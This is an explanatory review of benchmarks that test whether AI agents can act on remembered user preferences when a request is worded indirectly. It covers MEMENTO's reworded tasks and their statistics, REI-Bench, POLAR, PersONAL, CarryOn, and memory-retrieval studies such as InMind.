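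Let b be the number of tasks that the agent completed only with the original wording, and c the number it completed only with the indirect wording. When b is larger than c, the exact two-sided p-value is:

p = 2 × [C(b+c, 0) + C(b+c, 1) + … + C(b+c, c)] / 2^(b+c)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks from n. The factor of 2 counts equally uneven splits in the other direction. If five tasks changed and all five went from success to failure, p = 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625.

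The paper gives only totals, not the number of tasks each model completed with one wording but failed with the other. GPT-4o completed five fewer tasks with the indirect wording. It may have lost five and gained none, or lost six and gained one, but it can't have gained more than three because it failed only three with the original wording. Qwen failed ten with the original wording, so more combinations of losses and gains are possible.

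| Model | Tasks lost (b) | Tasks gained (c) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 2 | 0.180 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3 | 0.227 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 | 1 | 0.219 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 14 | 10 | 0.541 |

Neither model's drop is statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 under any split. GPT-4o's is close, since losing one more task and gaining none would have brought p down to 0.031. A one-sided test, which counts only drops and halves each figure in the table, would also give GPT-4o 0.031 if it gained no tasks. That test could be justified because the designers presumably expected the scores to fall, but a single gained task would put GPT-4o's p back above 0.05.

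None of this is evidence that the wording had no effect. Thirty tasks are simply too few to detect a moderate drop reliably.

Both models attempted the same 30 rewordings by the same two people, so their results are not independent. If those two people happened to write four or five confusing requests, both models would probably fail them, and the nine lost tasks would be only four or five pieces of evidence. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, turns the two best cases of 0.0625 and 0.125 into 0.046, just below the usual threshold, but it assumes that the tests are independent. Qwen's drop makes it less likely that GPT-4o simply had a bad run, but it adds little evidence about how either model would handle a different set of indirect requests.

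Scores can also change when the wording stays the same. For fully stated tasks, GPT-4o's success rate differed by more than ten points between the feasibility check and the main run. In another of the paper's experiments, on record format, GPT-4o completed 25 of 30 tasks with full records and the original requests. Those tasks also came ten each from three houses. If they were the same 30, which the paper doesn't specify, then GPT-4o's score varied by two tasks for reasons unrelated to the wording. The paper doesn't report repeated runs of the indirect requests. Running the original requests twice would be an easy way to see how many outcomes change by themselves.

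### What else the new wording changed

The tea request also became longer and now opens with a statement instead of a question, so even a drop well beyond chance would not show that the missing name caused it. A fair control would change the length and form but keep the name, for example "I'm about to start my afternoon tea time routine. Could you set things up for it?" If GPT-4o failed on that request as often as on the indirect version, the missing name would not explain the drop.

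Two of the three printed rewordings also keep a strong signal that the user has a preference. "As I like them" and "as I prefer" both direct the agent to its records. Someone who says only "I'm about to have tea" gives no such signal, so the agent must first realize there is a preference to look for. The printed examples don't test that step, so everyday requests might be harder.

Another experiment in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* suggests that such signals can help. Agents had to apply a known routine in a new place, and the instructions included wording such as "this time" to make clear that the old preference still applied. Qwen's success rate stayed at 75.0% and its percent complete rose from 75.0% to 85.8%, even though the task now required adapting the routine. The paper attributes the rise to the added cue. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 100% to 83.3%, sometimes because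 it used common sense instead of the remembered preference. The experiment used base tasks that GPT-4o consistently completed, so its score could not rise.

Some of MEMENTO's original requests were already indirect, such as one to decorate the bedroom "as I like". Another, "Could you set up the candle for a cozy evening?", gives a purpose. In the paper's example run, the agent failed that request because it put the candle on a TV table, while the user's routine required putting it first on a chair and then on a table. The paper doesn't list the 30 tasks, so either request may have been among them. If several of the 30 were already indirect, part of the experiment compared one indirect wording with another, and the drop would understate the effect of no longer naming the preference.

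The results also combine synonyms, contextual cues and causal hints. These require different abilities, so a model might handle synonyms perfectly and fail most causal hints. GPT-4o's five lost tasks could all come from one type. Even if the tasks were divided equally, there would be only ten of each type, too few for a useful comparison. The paper also doesn't separate personal objects from routines, although models had much more trouble with routines in the main test.

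Some of the reworded requests may have been faulty. The originals had passed six filters, and GPT-4o had completed each underlying task at least once in the feasibility check. The paper mentions only the two authors' own validation for the rewordings. One of the original filters removed requests that could be confused with another preference in the same house, and looser wording can bring that problem back. For example, a request to make the table comfortable for reading might fit both a reading setup and a record of how the user likes to study, so an agent could choose the wrong one without misreading the request.

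Human results on the reworded requests would help settle whether faulty requests caused the drop, but MEMENTO reports none. The four undergraduates in its human comparison completed every task, but they worked on a different set of 20. If people given the same five records completed all 30 requests, faulty requests could not explain the drop, but if they failed the same five as GPT-4o, the requests would be the more likely cause.

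### Whether the agent had the right record

In the main test, MEMENTO's software puts the gold memory into the prompt even when the search misses it. It is unclear from the appendix whether the software also did this for the reworded requests, but it probably did, since this is the paper's default whenever a request depends on memory. The paper explicitly describes one search in another experiment, on user profile memory, as running "without gold memory".

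If the software did supply the gold memory, GPT-4o had the record it needed in all eight of its failures. The extra failures would then come from how it read or used the records. An agent in a real home would have to find the record itself, so it could also fail because its search missed the record, and the drop could be larger.

The search could still have affected the results in this case, because it selected the other records in the prompt. A request about reading a book comfortably might retrieve other records about books or comfortable chairs, which the original wording would have left out. The agent would then have to pick the right record from a more confusing set.

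If the software did not supply the gold memory, some failures may have come from the memory search rather than the model's understanding. With the original wording, the search missed the right record in 3.5% of cases, or about one task in 30. If the new wording raised that to six tasks in 30, the five extra misses could account for GPT-4o's entire drop. A better search might then recover most of the lost tasks without any change to the language model. So many misses seem unlikely from the three printed pairs, where the new instructions share much of the originals' wording or meaning, but the other 27 pairs may be less similar.

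Task-by-task results would help to tell these cases apart. If the software did not supply the gold memory, the search would miss the same records for GPT-4o and Qwen, because it compares the same instructions for both. The two models should then tend to lose the same tasks. If they lost mostly different tasks, the search could not be the main cause. If they lost the same ones, the search might be at fault, but a confusing request could also cause both models to fail.

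### Newer models and a larger test

The first version of *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, from May 2025, included the experiment in its main discussion. The conference version moved it to the appendix, with the same scores and no results from newer models. In both versions, the designers say they plan to extend MEMENTO systematically to ambiguous and implicit references. The project website mentions neither the 30 tasks nor an extension.

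The scores apply to two models from 2024 and are a poor guide to how often a 2026 model would fail the same requests. MEMENTO already has the tasks for a larger test. If its designers reworded all 201 single-memory requests and an agent again lost a net one task in six, it would complete about 33 fewer tasks, far too many to attribute to chance. Dividing the requests evenly among the three kinds of rewording would also give about 67 of each.

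## Other robot tests in which the target is not named

Several other tests give robots requests that leave them to work out which object the user means. One of these, REI-Bench, compared different wordings of the same tasks. Its planners did worse when indirect expressions replaced the objects' names, as GPT-4o and Qwen did on MEMENTO's 30 reworded tasks. But the user had mentioned those objects earlier in the same conversation, so the planners didn't need long-term memory. POLAR and CarryOn test whether robots can use information from earlier tasks or conversations, but they don't isolate the effect of the wording. PersONAL's requests name the object's owner rather than the object.

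### REI-Bench: indirect references within a conversation

People often name a thing once and then refer to it as "it" or "that heavy thing". In *REI-Bench*, Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025) measured how well language models plan household tasks when users talk this way. They argue that elderly people and children, whom household robots should serve most, use such vague expressions especially often.

The tasks come from ALFRED, a collection of household chores for a simulated robot. The researchers kept a chore only if Llama 3.1 8B could complete it using SayCan, a method in which a language model rates the robot's possible next skills. GPT-4o-mini then wrote dialogue for those chores.

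The examples use three levels of wording, from explicit names to implicit expressions, and three kinds of dialogue: a standard version, one with irrelevant material and one with some of the context missing. Combining these gives nine difficulty levels. There are 2,700 examples, or 300 per level if the levels are equal in size.

In one example, "the heated one" refers to a potato. A user might mention the potato while talking about lunch and later ask the robot to put "the heated one" on the table. The planner has the whole conversation in its prompt, so it only has to connect the phrase with a word a few lines earlier. To respond to "I'm about to have tea", the agent must instead connect an occasion with an arrangement from another day.

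The tests used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeekMath-7B, all released in 2024, on a subset of 1,000 tasks. Jiang and colleagues report that vague wording lowered success rates by up to 36.9%. If that means percentage points, and the subset contained equal numbers of tasks from all nine levels, the largest drop was about 41 tasks out of 111, far too many to be chance. The typical drop was smaller. Irrelevant material and missing context had less effect than vague wording.

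The selection of chores exaggerates some of the drops. Llama 3.1 8B had already completed every chore with SayCan, so its score with that method could only stay the same or fall. Any change to the prompt, including adding a conversation, would probably cause some failures. Comparing explicit and implicit wording within the same kind of dialogue removes much of this problem, because both versions include a conversation.

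Most failures came from plans that left out an object the task needed, and the rest arose in execution. For the potato, a plan with a missing object might send the robot to the table with nothing to put there. These omissions suggest that the planner often failed to identify what the phrase referred to, rather than choosing the wrong object.

### Rewriting the request before planning

Jiang and colleagues tried four prompting methods to reduce these failures:

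- An "aware prompt" alerts the model to vague references.
- Chain-of-thought prompting has it reason in steps before answering.
- In-context learning adds worked examples to the prompt.
- "Task-oriented context cognition" has it replace the vague expressions and write a short, clear instruction, which it then uses for planning.

The last method would change "put the heated one on the table" to "put the heated potato on the table" before the model chose any actions. This method gave the best results. The aware prompt did not get the models to reason enough about the references. Chain-of-thought prompting and worked examples made the prompts much longer, which is a drawback for a robot with limited computing power.

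The rewriting step uses the same model and the same conversation, so the improvement can't come from extra information. The models could evidently resolve some of these references when that was their only task, but not while also writing a plan. A larger model might need the separate step less. But if the model writes "carrot" instead of "potato" during rewriting, the planner will receive a clear instruction to fetch the wrong thing.

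### POLAR: finding one object from earlier interactions

*Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2026) describes a test in which the agent has to find one particular object, such as one of several backpacks, using what the user said about it during earlier tasks. The agent sees the simulated house through a camera, and its only physical task is to get within two meters of the target. The researchers' memory system for this agent is called POLAR.

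As in MEMENTO, each target has one instruction for an acquisition stage and another for the later test. GPT-5 wrote both. In one example from the acquisition stage, the user asks for "the backpack I grabbed on retreat last spring" and adds that it is their pick for weekend getaways. The object and the agent start in different places in the two stages, so repeating the old route won't work.

The evaluation has four kinds of task:

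- In single-memory tasks, one earlier interaction identifies the object.
- In joint tasks, the agent must combine clues from two or three interactions.
- In distractor tasks, the house contains other objects of the same type.
- In temporal tasks, the information has changed. The user may have a new use for an object, or the same description may now apply to a different object.

In these joint tasks the agent looks for only one object, whereas in MEMENTO's it has to fulfill two separate requests. A lower score here would therefore not simply reflect having twice as much to do.

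### The memory graph

POLAR stores memories in a graph (a network of linked entries) centered on the user's objects. After a task, it splits what the user said into short statements, each containing one fact about an object. The backpack might have one statement about the retreat and another about weekend getaways. POLAR calls these facts semantic memory, a term that MEMENTO uses for its map of the house.

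The system also condenses the agent's route into a short note on whether the search succeeded and which rooms were unpromising. It attaches the facts and the note to an existing object if the object's ID matches or its picture looks similar, and otherwise creates a new object. If two objects share nearly the same fact, both link to one statement. The links are dated so the agent can favor recent information.

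When a new request arrives, POLAR uses embeddings to find the five most similar statements. It follows their links to the objects and collects the old instructions and search notes. The language model then decides which object the user means and where to look first.

In the paper's case study, three users make the same indirect request, "Bring my trip to-go!" POLAR chooses a backpack for one, headphones for another and a book about Belgium for the third. Without any history, the agent gives all three the same generic answer and searches the living room.

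The instruction is also ambiguous. The user who gets headphones had said they always reach for the headphones on long drives, but they had also asked for the keys to an old car that they "road-tripped across the country". The headphones seem the more likely choice, though a person might well ask which item the user meant. In its explanation, the model describes the headphones as "found during a road trip", which seems to mix up the two memories.

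### Whether the graph helped

Lee and colleagues compared an agent with no history, one with 15 raw records and one with the graph. The 15 records were a random sample that always included the gold memory. The graph had to find the relevant fact itself, so in this respect the comparison favored the raw records. These are the success rates on single-memory tasks:

| Model | No history | Raw history | Graph |
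|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 8.33% | 24.39% | 24.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 10.00% | 24.14% | 30.56% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 6.82% | 13.50% | 25.30% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 5.75% | 18.05% | 23.17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | 20.00% | 27.27% | 28.75% |

Averaged over the five models, raw history added about 11 points and the graph added another 5. This further gain varied widely by model. It was nearly 12 points for GPT-4o-mini but only a tenth of a point for GPT-5.

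On joint tasks, every model had its highest success rate with the graph, but the gains over raw history were only one to four percentage points. When the information had changed, GPT-5 rose from 7.69% with raw history to 13.51% with the graph, while GPT-4o-mini fell slightly from 11.76% to 11.54%. Agents using the graph also went to the wrong object of the right type less often.

The search notes may account for part of the benefit. In a separate comparison, for which the paper doesn't specify the model, the agent reached 31.1% with only the old instructions, 36.2% when POLAR's search notes were added, and 31.9% when the full routes were added instead. Because the notes help the agent search the house, they could raise its score even if it were no better at working out which object the user meant.

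Even with the graph, all five models failed on at least two-thirds of these single-memory tasks. But the agents also had to recognize objects from camera images and find their way around, so these scores aren't directly comparable with MEMENTO's. The agents did better in the acquisition stage, when the instructions included the personal information. That difference mixes the effects of having to use memory and of the new wording. A test of the wording alone would give the agent the same memories and compare "my trip to-go" with "the backpack I took on retreat".

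### How many episodes are behind POLAR's scores

An episode is one attempt at one task. Lee and colleagues report 1,817 episodes in four homes, but not how many episodes each score is based on. If each score is the percentage of episodes that succeeded, the smallest counts that match GPT-5's single-memory results are 1 success in 12 with no history, 10 in 41 with raw history and 12 in 49 with the graph. The actual counts could be larger, for example 4 in 48 instead of 1 in 12.

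All three percentages could come from the same set of episodes only if that set contained at least 984 episodes, more than half of the dataset. The three conditions more probably used different numbers of episodes. The difference of 0.1 percentage points between raw history and the graph would then come from different sets of tasks, and it would be too small to matter even if the tasks were identical.

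The distractor scores probably come from very few episodes. All 15 are multiples of 2.5%, which would be unlikely if each came from hundreds of attempts. GPT-5 scored 25%, 25% and 37.5% in the three conditions, which would fit 2, 2 and 3 successes out of 8. Qwen2.5-VL's rise from 20% to 60% could be 2 and 6 successes out of 10.

A few other entries look wrong. With raw history, Qwen3-VL-8B has exactly the same success and movement-efficiency scores on single-memory tasks as on joint tasks. GPT-5 has an 18.42% success rate on joint tasks with raw history, but an efficiency score of 0.00. The efficiency score credits each success according to how direct the route was, so a zero would normally mean no successes. The results support giving these agents some history, since all five models did better with it on single-memory tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that the graph works better than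 raw records.

### PersONAL: a request that names the owner

An agent can also fail to reach the right object when the request and the necessary information are both explicit. *PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025) pairs a request such as "Navigate to Carl's backpack" with a description of who owns what. The agent has to match Carl with the right object in the description and then find that object in the house. It doesn't have to remember anything from an earlier day or recognize a paraphrase.

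The test has 2,020 episodes in more than 30 photorealistic homes. On the easy level, each person owns one object. On the medium level, people may own several, and on the hard level, they may also share them. The descriptions average 67 words on the easy level and 148 on the hard one.

| Navigator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneMap | 38.17% | 28.61% | 20.00% | 28.93% |
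| VLFM | 12.50% | 10.49% | 7.82% | 9.88% |
| Five people | 70.21% | 65.22% | 60.13% | 63.54% |

OneMap and VLFM are navigation systems that build a map while searching for an object. For both, a language model first picked out the target from the description. Human participants attempted a sample of 50 episodes from each level, using the same kind of camera view. They reached 86% when they could study a map of the house beforehand, so finding their way around accounted for much of their difficulty.

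Ziliotto and colleagues think one of the main obstacles is the object detector, the software that recognizes things in camera images. The language model can select the right description, such as a particular cabinet beside a refrigerator, but the detector often can't handle such long or complex descriptions, so the agent may fail even after correctly working out what the user wants.

They also tried a version in which the agent explored the house first and then marked the target on its map. Their best method used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to break down the ownership description. The method found 25.3% of targets on the easy level and 15.2% on the hard one, compared with 95.3% and 83.4% for people, who could rotate and zoom a 3D model of the house.

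PersONAL and POLAR use different agents and rules, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of naming the target. But OneMap's 28.93% suggests that problems with vision and navigation could cause most of the failures in POLAR, where the success rate is about 25%. PersONAL's hard level also adds owners, objects and longer descriptions at once, so the decline from easy to hard could come from the language, the search or both.

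### CarryOn: "go pick up mine"

CarryOn (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a robot system that keeps information about its users between conversations. In one test, a user shows the robot a photograph of an object and says "this is mine". In a later conversation, the user says "go pick up mine", and the system has to choose whether to send the robot to the garage, the dining table, the kitchen or the study desk. The test ends with that choice, and the robot does not physically move.

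The planner, Qwen3-VL-32B from 2025, chose the right place for all 88 of these requests when it had memory, and for 77 when it had no memory and received the photograph with "go pick up this". Its median time fell from 34.6 seconds to 7.1 with memory. But the memory also listed what was in each place, so the planner could avoid searching. Much of the gain may have come from that list rather than from remembering whose object was in the photograph.

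Requests that named the object are a better comparison for judging the effect of the wording. With memory available, the planner also got all 88 of those right, so leaving out the object's name did not lower its accuracy. But the test was easy in other ways. "Mine" repeats the user's own word from when they showed the photograph, so it is closer to an explicit reference than to a paraphrase. The planner also had all of the user's stored information in its prompt, so it didn't have to search for it. The choice would have been harder if the user had shown it photographs of a cup, a hat and a bag, and called each of them "mine".

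Wang and colleagues also tested stored preferences on a real robot. A user described their sandwich preferences in one conversation, the researchers restarted the program, and the user then said only "Make me a sandwich." All 24 actions the planner sent to the robot were correct, as they were when the request listed the ingredients. After the user changed their diet in another conversation, 20 of 24 were correct. A sandwich takes three or four actions, such as adding lettuce, in the paper's logged examples, so 24 actions might represent only six to eight sandwiches.

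In another experiment, the user gave something closer to a contextual cue by mentioning an activity, such as going to the gym, and the robot chose what to pack from a cap, a cup, an umbrella, a charger and a towel. The planner got all 16 actions right with the user's habits in memory, and 16 of 20 right when it had to rely on common sense. With two users' profiles stored together, it got 16 of 18. The habits included choices that common sense would miss, such as the paper's example of a user who takes a charger everywhere, "even to the gym". The samples are small, but the results suggest that a 2025 model can apply a remembered habit to a new situation when it is given the whole profile.

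### Which results apply to long-term preferences

The tests differ in what they changed and in where the agent could find the missing information.

| Test | What changed | Where the information was | Camera images | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMENTO, 30 reworded tasks | Wording | Records of past tasks | No | Move objects to the right places |
| REI-Bench | Wording and dialogue | The current conversation | No | Plan a household chore |
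| POLAR | Available history and type of task | Earlier tasks | Yes | Get near one object |
| PersONAL | Number of owners and objects | A description given with the request | Yes | Reach or locate one object |
| CarryOn, "mine" | Memory and wording together | A photograph from an earlier conversation | Yes | Choose one of four places |

REI-Bench is the best independent evidence that indirect wording can itself cause failures, because it compares explicit and implicit versions of household tasks. However, it tests the use of recent dialogue rather than long-term memory, and its models were small even by 2024 standards. An agent could resolve every "it" in a conversation and still not connect a user's tiredness with a tea routine it learned last week. PersONAL doesn't test long-term memory either, since each request includes the ownership description.

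POLAR and CarryOn are relevant to long-term preferences, although the history in both comes from staged interactions, not months of living with someone. POLAR's target is always a single object, while CarryOn's sandwich and packing tasks require the planner to apply a diet or a habit to several choices. Both include preferences that change, which MEMENTO's 30 reworded tasks do not test. CarryOn's near-perfect scores and POLAR's low ones are not directly comparable, because CarryOn counted correct decisions by the planner, while POLAR counted an episode as a success only if the agent also found the object.

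## Finding a memory that shares no words with the request

CarryOn's planner had everything the robot knew about a user in its prompt, so no relevant record could be left out. An agent with hundreds of records has to search them first, and the search may miss a preference that the request doesn't name. The clearest evidence of this failure comes from InMind, a 2026 test of chat assistants. Memory systems in that test recalled most facts about a user when asked directly, but rarely found the same facts when a question depended on them indirectly. InMind uses questions chosen to be hard for similarity search, so its scores don't show how often household requests would fail.

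### The search runs before the model reads anything

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, write the usual design as two steps:

M̂ = Retrieve(M, q)

a = LLM(q, M̂)

Here q is the request, M is the full set of stored records, M̂ is the few that the search selects, and a is the answer. In the first step, only a similarity score connects the request to the records. The language model can infer that tea would help a tired person because it contains caffeine, but it does so in the second step, after the search has selected M̂. If the tea record is not in M̂, the model can only guess the user's preference.

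This design assumes that if a request needs a certain memory, a score computed from the request can find it. The paper calls this the retrieval hypothesis. A designer could make the hypothesis true by having a language model read every record for every request, but that takes far more computation than comparing embeddings, so most systems search first.

### Counting the shared words

In full, Monday's instruction might be: "Bring the teapot and the white cup from the kitchen counter to the living-room table and put them next to each other. That's my afternoon tea routine." It has 27 words, and only the last five name the routine. The table shows which of the 27 also appear in each later request.

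| Request | Shared words about the routine | Other shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit name: "Can you set my afternoon tea time routine?" | afternoon, tea, routine | my |
| MEMENTO's indirect version: "I'm about to enjoy my afternoon tea", followed by a request to set "things up as I like them" | afternoon, tea | to, my, them |
| Contextual cue: "It's nearly time for my tea. Could you get things ready the way I like?" | tea | my, the |
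| Synonym: "Could you lay out my four o'clock cuppa, same as always?" | None | my |
| Causal hint: "I'm flagging and it's a long evening. Could you put out what gets me going again?" | None | and, put |

Suppose the agent also has this record: "Bring the blanket from the sofa to the bed and put the book next to it. That's my routine for a long evening." The causal hint shares "and", "put", "a", "long" and "evening" with it, so a search that counted shared words would rank this record above the one about tea.

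BM25, a standard word-matching method, gives more weight to rare words, so a single match on "tea" can outweigh several matches on "my" and "the" if few other records mention tea. The word "cuppa" is almost useless to BM25 because it does not occur in Monday's instruction.

### Why a synonym is easier than a causal hint

Embeddings can do better with "cuppa". People use "cuppa" and "cup of tea" in similar sentences, so an embedding model tends to place them close together.

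A causal hint connects two things that people may describe quite differently. Tiredness and tea appear together in ordinary writing, so an embedding may capture part of the link. But tiredness also appears with coffee, early nights and blankets, and the record about the bed may be just as close to the request. Li, Du and colleagues argue that an embedding can capture an association only where the relation is reflected in its training text. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), similarly notes that semantic similarity can identify what resembles something but not what caused it.

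Some causal hints are easier to match. If Monday's instruction had mentioned the user's grandmother, the request "Do the thing my grandmother taught me" would share the distinctive word "grandmother" with it. The search has most trouble when the reason connecting the request to the instruction is general knowledge that neither text contains.

With k = 5, the search misses the tea record whenever five others score higher, even if the tea record is fairly similar to the request. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) found that an embedding model gave high scores to parts of a conversation that shared words or a topic with the question, even when they contributed little to the answer.

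Wang (2026), in *Context-Triggered Associative Retrieval through Lexical Conditioning*, demonstrated this crowding on a small scale. In one example, six households arrive at a food pantry at once, and records about pantries rank above the useful record, which describes a theater that staggered coat collection. Across four such situations, an ordinary embedding search put none of the 24 relevant matches in its top ten. When Wang gave priority to records with little shared wording and ranked those by the same embedding scores, the search found 21. Picking at random within that group would be expected to find about 13, so the embeddings had evidently captured some of the likeness. However, Wang also used the scores to construct the material, so the experiment shows that crowding can happen but doesn't measure how often.

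### MEMENTO's search with explicit requests

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* measured how often MEMENTO's search missed the memory a task needed on the 201 single-memory tasks, most of which name the preference. The search missed it in 28 tasks (13.9%) when it retrieved three records and in 7 tasks (3.5%) when it retrieved five.

These searches were easy because the agent searched only the current house's records. There were 201 records across 12 houses, or about 17 per house on average. Five records picked at random would have missed the right one about 70% of the time. In a home with 500 records, five would be 1% of the total, and many more records could rank above the right one.

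The designers also tried two common improvements. Reranking takes the ten most similar records, has the language model score each against the request, and keeps the best three or five. Query expansion has the model reword the request before the search. In these runs, the software did not guarantee that the gold memory would be in the prompt.

| Model, both from 2024 | Search | Missed, k = 3 | Success rate, k = 3 | Missed, k = 5 | Success rate, k = 5 |
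|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similarity only | 13.9% | 79.5% | 3.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | Reranking | 2.5% | 84.1% | 1.5% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | Query expansion | 9.0% | 81.1% | 1.5% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Similarity only | 13.9% | 70.1% | 3.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Reranking | 7.6% | 67.2% | 2.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Query expansion | 8.5% | 69.2% | 4.0% | 66.2% |

The changes reduced misses in seven of the eight comparisons with plain similarity search, but raised the success rate in only two, both for GPT-4o with three records. The paper attributes this to the improved searches also retrieving records that resembled the request but were irrelevant to the task. Chance probably contributed too, since most of the differences in the table are no larger than a few points. Qwen, for example, scored 70.0% here with five records that might not have included the right one, but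 only 67.2% in the main test, where the right one was always included.

With five records, only seven tasks lacked the gold memory, so a better search could have added at most 3.5 points. Indirect requests might leave more room for improvement, but reranking would still fail if the right record was not among the first ten.

The paper gives no miss rate for its 30 indirect requests. That figure would be easy to obtain without running the agent, because the search compares only the new request with the stored instructions.

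### How InMind separates three kinds of failure

An assistant may fail to use something a user once told it because it never stored the fact, because the language model lacks the knowledge to connect the fact to the request, or because the search did not find it. InMind tests these explanations separately.

Each of its 125 tasks has a personal fact, a direct question and an indirect question. In one, the user mentions a tree-nut allergy. The direct question is about the allergy itself, and the indirect one is a request for a macaron recipe. A good answer to the request should warn that macarons usually contain almond flour. In another task, a user with a two-year-old asks how to make corn kernels tasty, but the kernels are a choking risk. In a third, a Tesla driver asks for a route through rural Montana and Wyoming, and the answer should take account of charging stops.

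Language models wrote most of the tasks from public documents, such as allergy guidance and workplace safety rules. The models had to take the link between fact and question from the document, so that the test would not consist only of associations that models make easily. Experts checked every task and wrote 12 themselves.

The designers inserted each fact into the ninth of 47 chat sessions and ran the remaining 38 before asking anything. They then made three checks:

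- The direct question tested whether the system had stored the fact and could return it.
- A separate run put the fact straight into the prompt with the indirect question, which tested whether the model could make the connection.
- For each indirect question, a judge model examined the text that the system had given to the answering model, without seeing the answer. This "target recall" measured whether the fact had got through.

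### InMind's results

With the fact in the prompt, GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, answered 105 of the 125 indirect questions correctly (84.0%). The same model then answered with six memory systems and with a plain search that retrieved the five most similar pieces of conversation. These are the results with the larger of two embedding models:

| Memory | Direct question | Fact reached the model | Indirect question |
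|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in prompt | Not tested | 100.0% | 84.0% |
| Plain embedding search | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| A-Mem | 100.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| A-RAG | 93.6% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| xMemory | 91.2% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Mem0 | 76.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0% | 2.4% | 5.6% |

A-Mem returned every fact when asked for it directly, but returned the relevant fact for only 15 of the 125 indirect questions. So neither storage nor GPT-5-mini's general knowledge was the problem. The systems organize and search their memories in different ways, including graphs and repeated searches by an agent, but none came close to the 84.0% that GPT-5-mini reached when given the fact.

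MemoryOS, HippoRAG 2 and the plain search have higher indirect scores than target recall. This should be impossible, because the scoring rule required the fact to be in the model's context. The judge, also GPT-5-mini, sometimes accepted a general warning as if it came from memory. An expert reviewed 100 of its decisions on indirect questions and found 15 errors, all cases where it accepted an answer it should have rejected. The true scores are therefore probably lower.

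Li, Du and colleagues also scored the answers regardless of what the search had found. On this measure, the retrieval set-ups scored between 18.4% and 29.6%. With the smaller embedding model, plain search retrieved the relevant fact for only one question, yet 27 answers contained the right advice. GPT-5-mini can evidently get about a fifth of these questions right through general caution, for instance by mentioning that macarons contain almonds.

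### A larger embedding model

The smaller embedding model, MiniLM, represents a text with 384 numbers, and the larger one, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, uses 3,072. Switching to the larger model raised target recall for all six memory systems. A-Mem's recall rose from 2.4% to 12.0%, or from 3 tasks to 15. Scores on the indirect questions rose for five systems and fell for HippoRAG 2, but most of these changes were only a few tasks.

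The overall improvement fits the idea that larger embedding models encode more general knowledge, so they may place "grapefruit" closer to the drugs it interacts with. But the improvement was small compared with a gap of almost 70 points. The experiment compared only two embedding models, so it can't show how much a better one might narrow that gap.

### Searching again, or checking every record

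A-RAG's agent could search up to 15 times for each question, but scored only 7.2%. Searching again helps only if the agent writes a better query. If a user asks about using lilies as a centerpiece, the agent should check whether they have a cat, because many lilies are poisonous to cats. To write that query, the agent must connect lilies with cats before it has retrieved any record of a cat. It might also need to check for other pets, toddlers or guests with allergies.

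A household agent may have fewer possibilities to try. For "what gets me going again", it could search for tea, coffee, music and a cold drink. These four searches might well find Monday's record, although neither InMind nor MEMENTO tested this case.

*Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with InMind, had a model called Jev judge how useful each stored exchange was for answering the question. With 241 exchanges per task, Jev ranked the right one first in 84.8% of cases. On the same exchanges, BM25 put it in the top five at most 4.8% of the time, and MiniLM at most 2.4%. Given Jev's top five, GPT-5-mini answered 76.0% of the indirect questions correctly.

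This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the memories stayed the same and only the method of choosing among them changed. A comparison on 20 of the tasks also supports it. Jev and Qwen3.5-9B, both built on large language models, each ranked the right exchange in their top 50 for 18 tasks, while a much smaller model with less general knowledge did so for 6.

Other researchers have found a milder form of the same weakness. *Towards Root Memory* (2026) tests memories that have an implicit logical connection to the question. The best retrieval baseline reached 43.41% accuracy, and GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max did substantially better when given the complete memory. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), embedding search returned an average of 40% of the records relevant to an answer in its top ten results, and similarity had almost no correlation with how much a record helped.

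### A profile that is always in view

InMind also tested a setup without search. GPT-5-mini kept one text file of at most 200 lines about the user, rewrote it after every session, and received the whole file with each question. It answered 68.8% of the indirect questions correctly and 98.4% of the direct ones.

The profile recovered most of the difference between 16.0% and 84.0%, which supports the view that the search was the main obstacle. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the profile also differed from the other systems in how it wrote and stored facts. Putting a profile in every prompt is also not enough by itself, because the profile has to contain the right facts. MemoryOS puts a user profile in every prompt too, but the needed fact rarely reached the model.

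In this experiment, GPT-5-mini had instructions to keep a fact only if it would change the assistant's advice or if forgetting it would upset or harm the user. An allergy clearly qualifies, but how someone likes the table laid for tea might not, so a household profile would need a different rule. The 17 or so preferences in an average MEMENTO house would fit easily into 200 lines, but after some years the file could fill up, and new facts would push out old ones. Li, Du and colleagues present the profile as a diagnostic tool and warn that showing a model everything about a user on every turn is worse for privacy than retrieving a few facts.

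### LoCoMo-Plus: separating the cue from the trigger

In *Locomo-Plus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) also tested memories that don't resemble the later message. They call the original remark the cue and the later message the trigger. In one pair, the user mentions saving for a vintage convertible, then months later says that camping trips make them happier than buying things.

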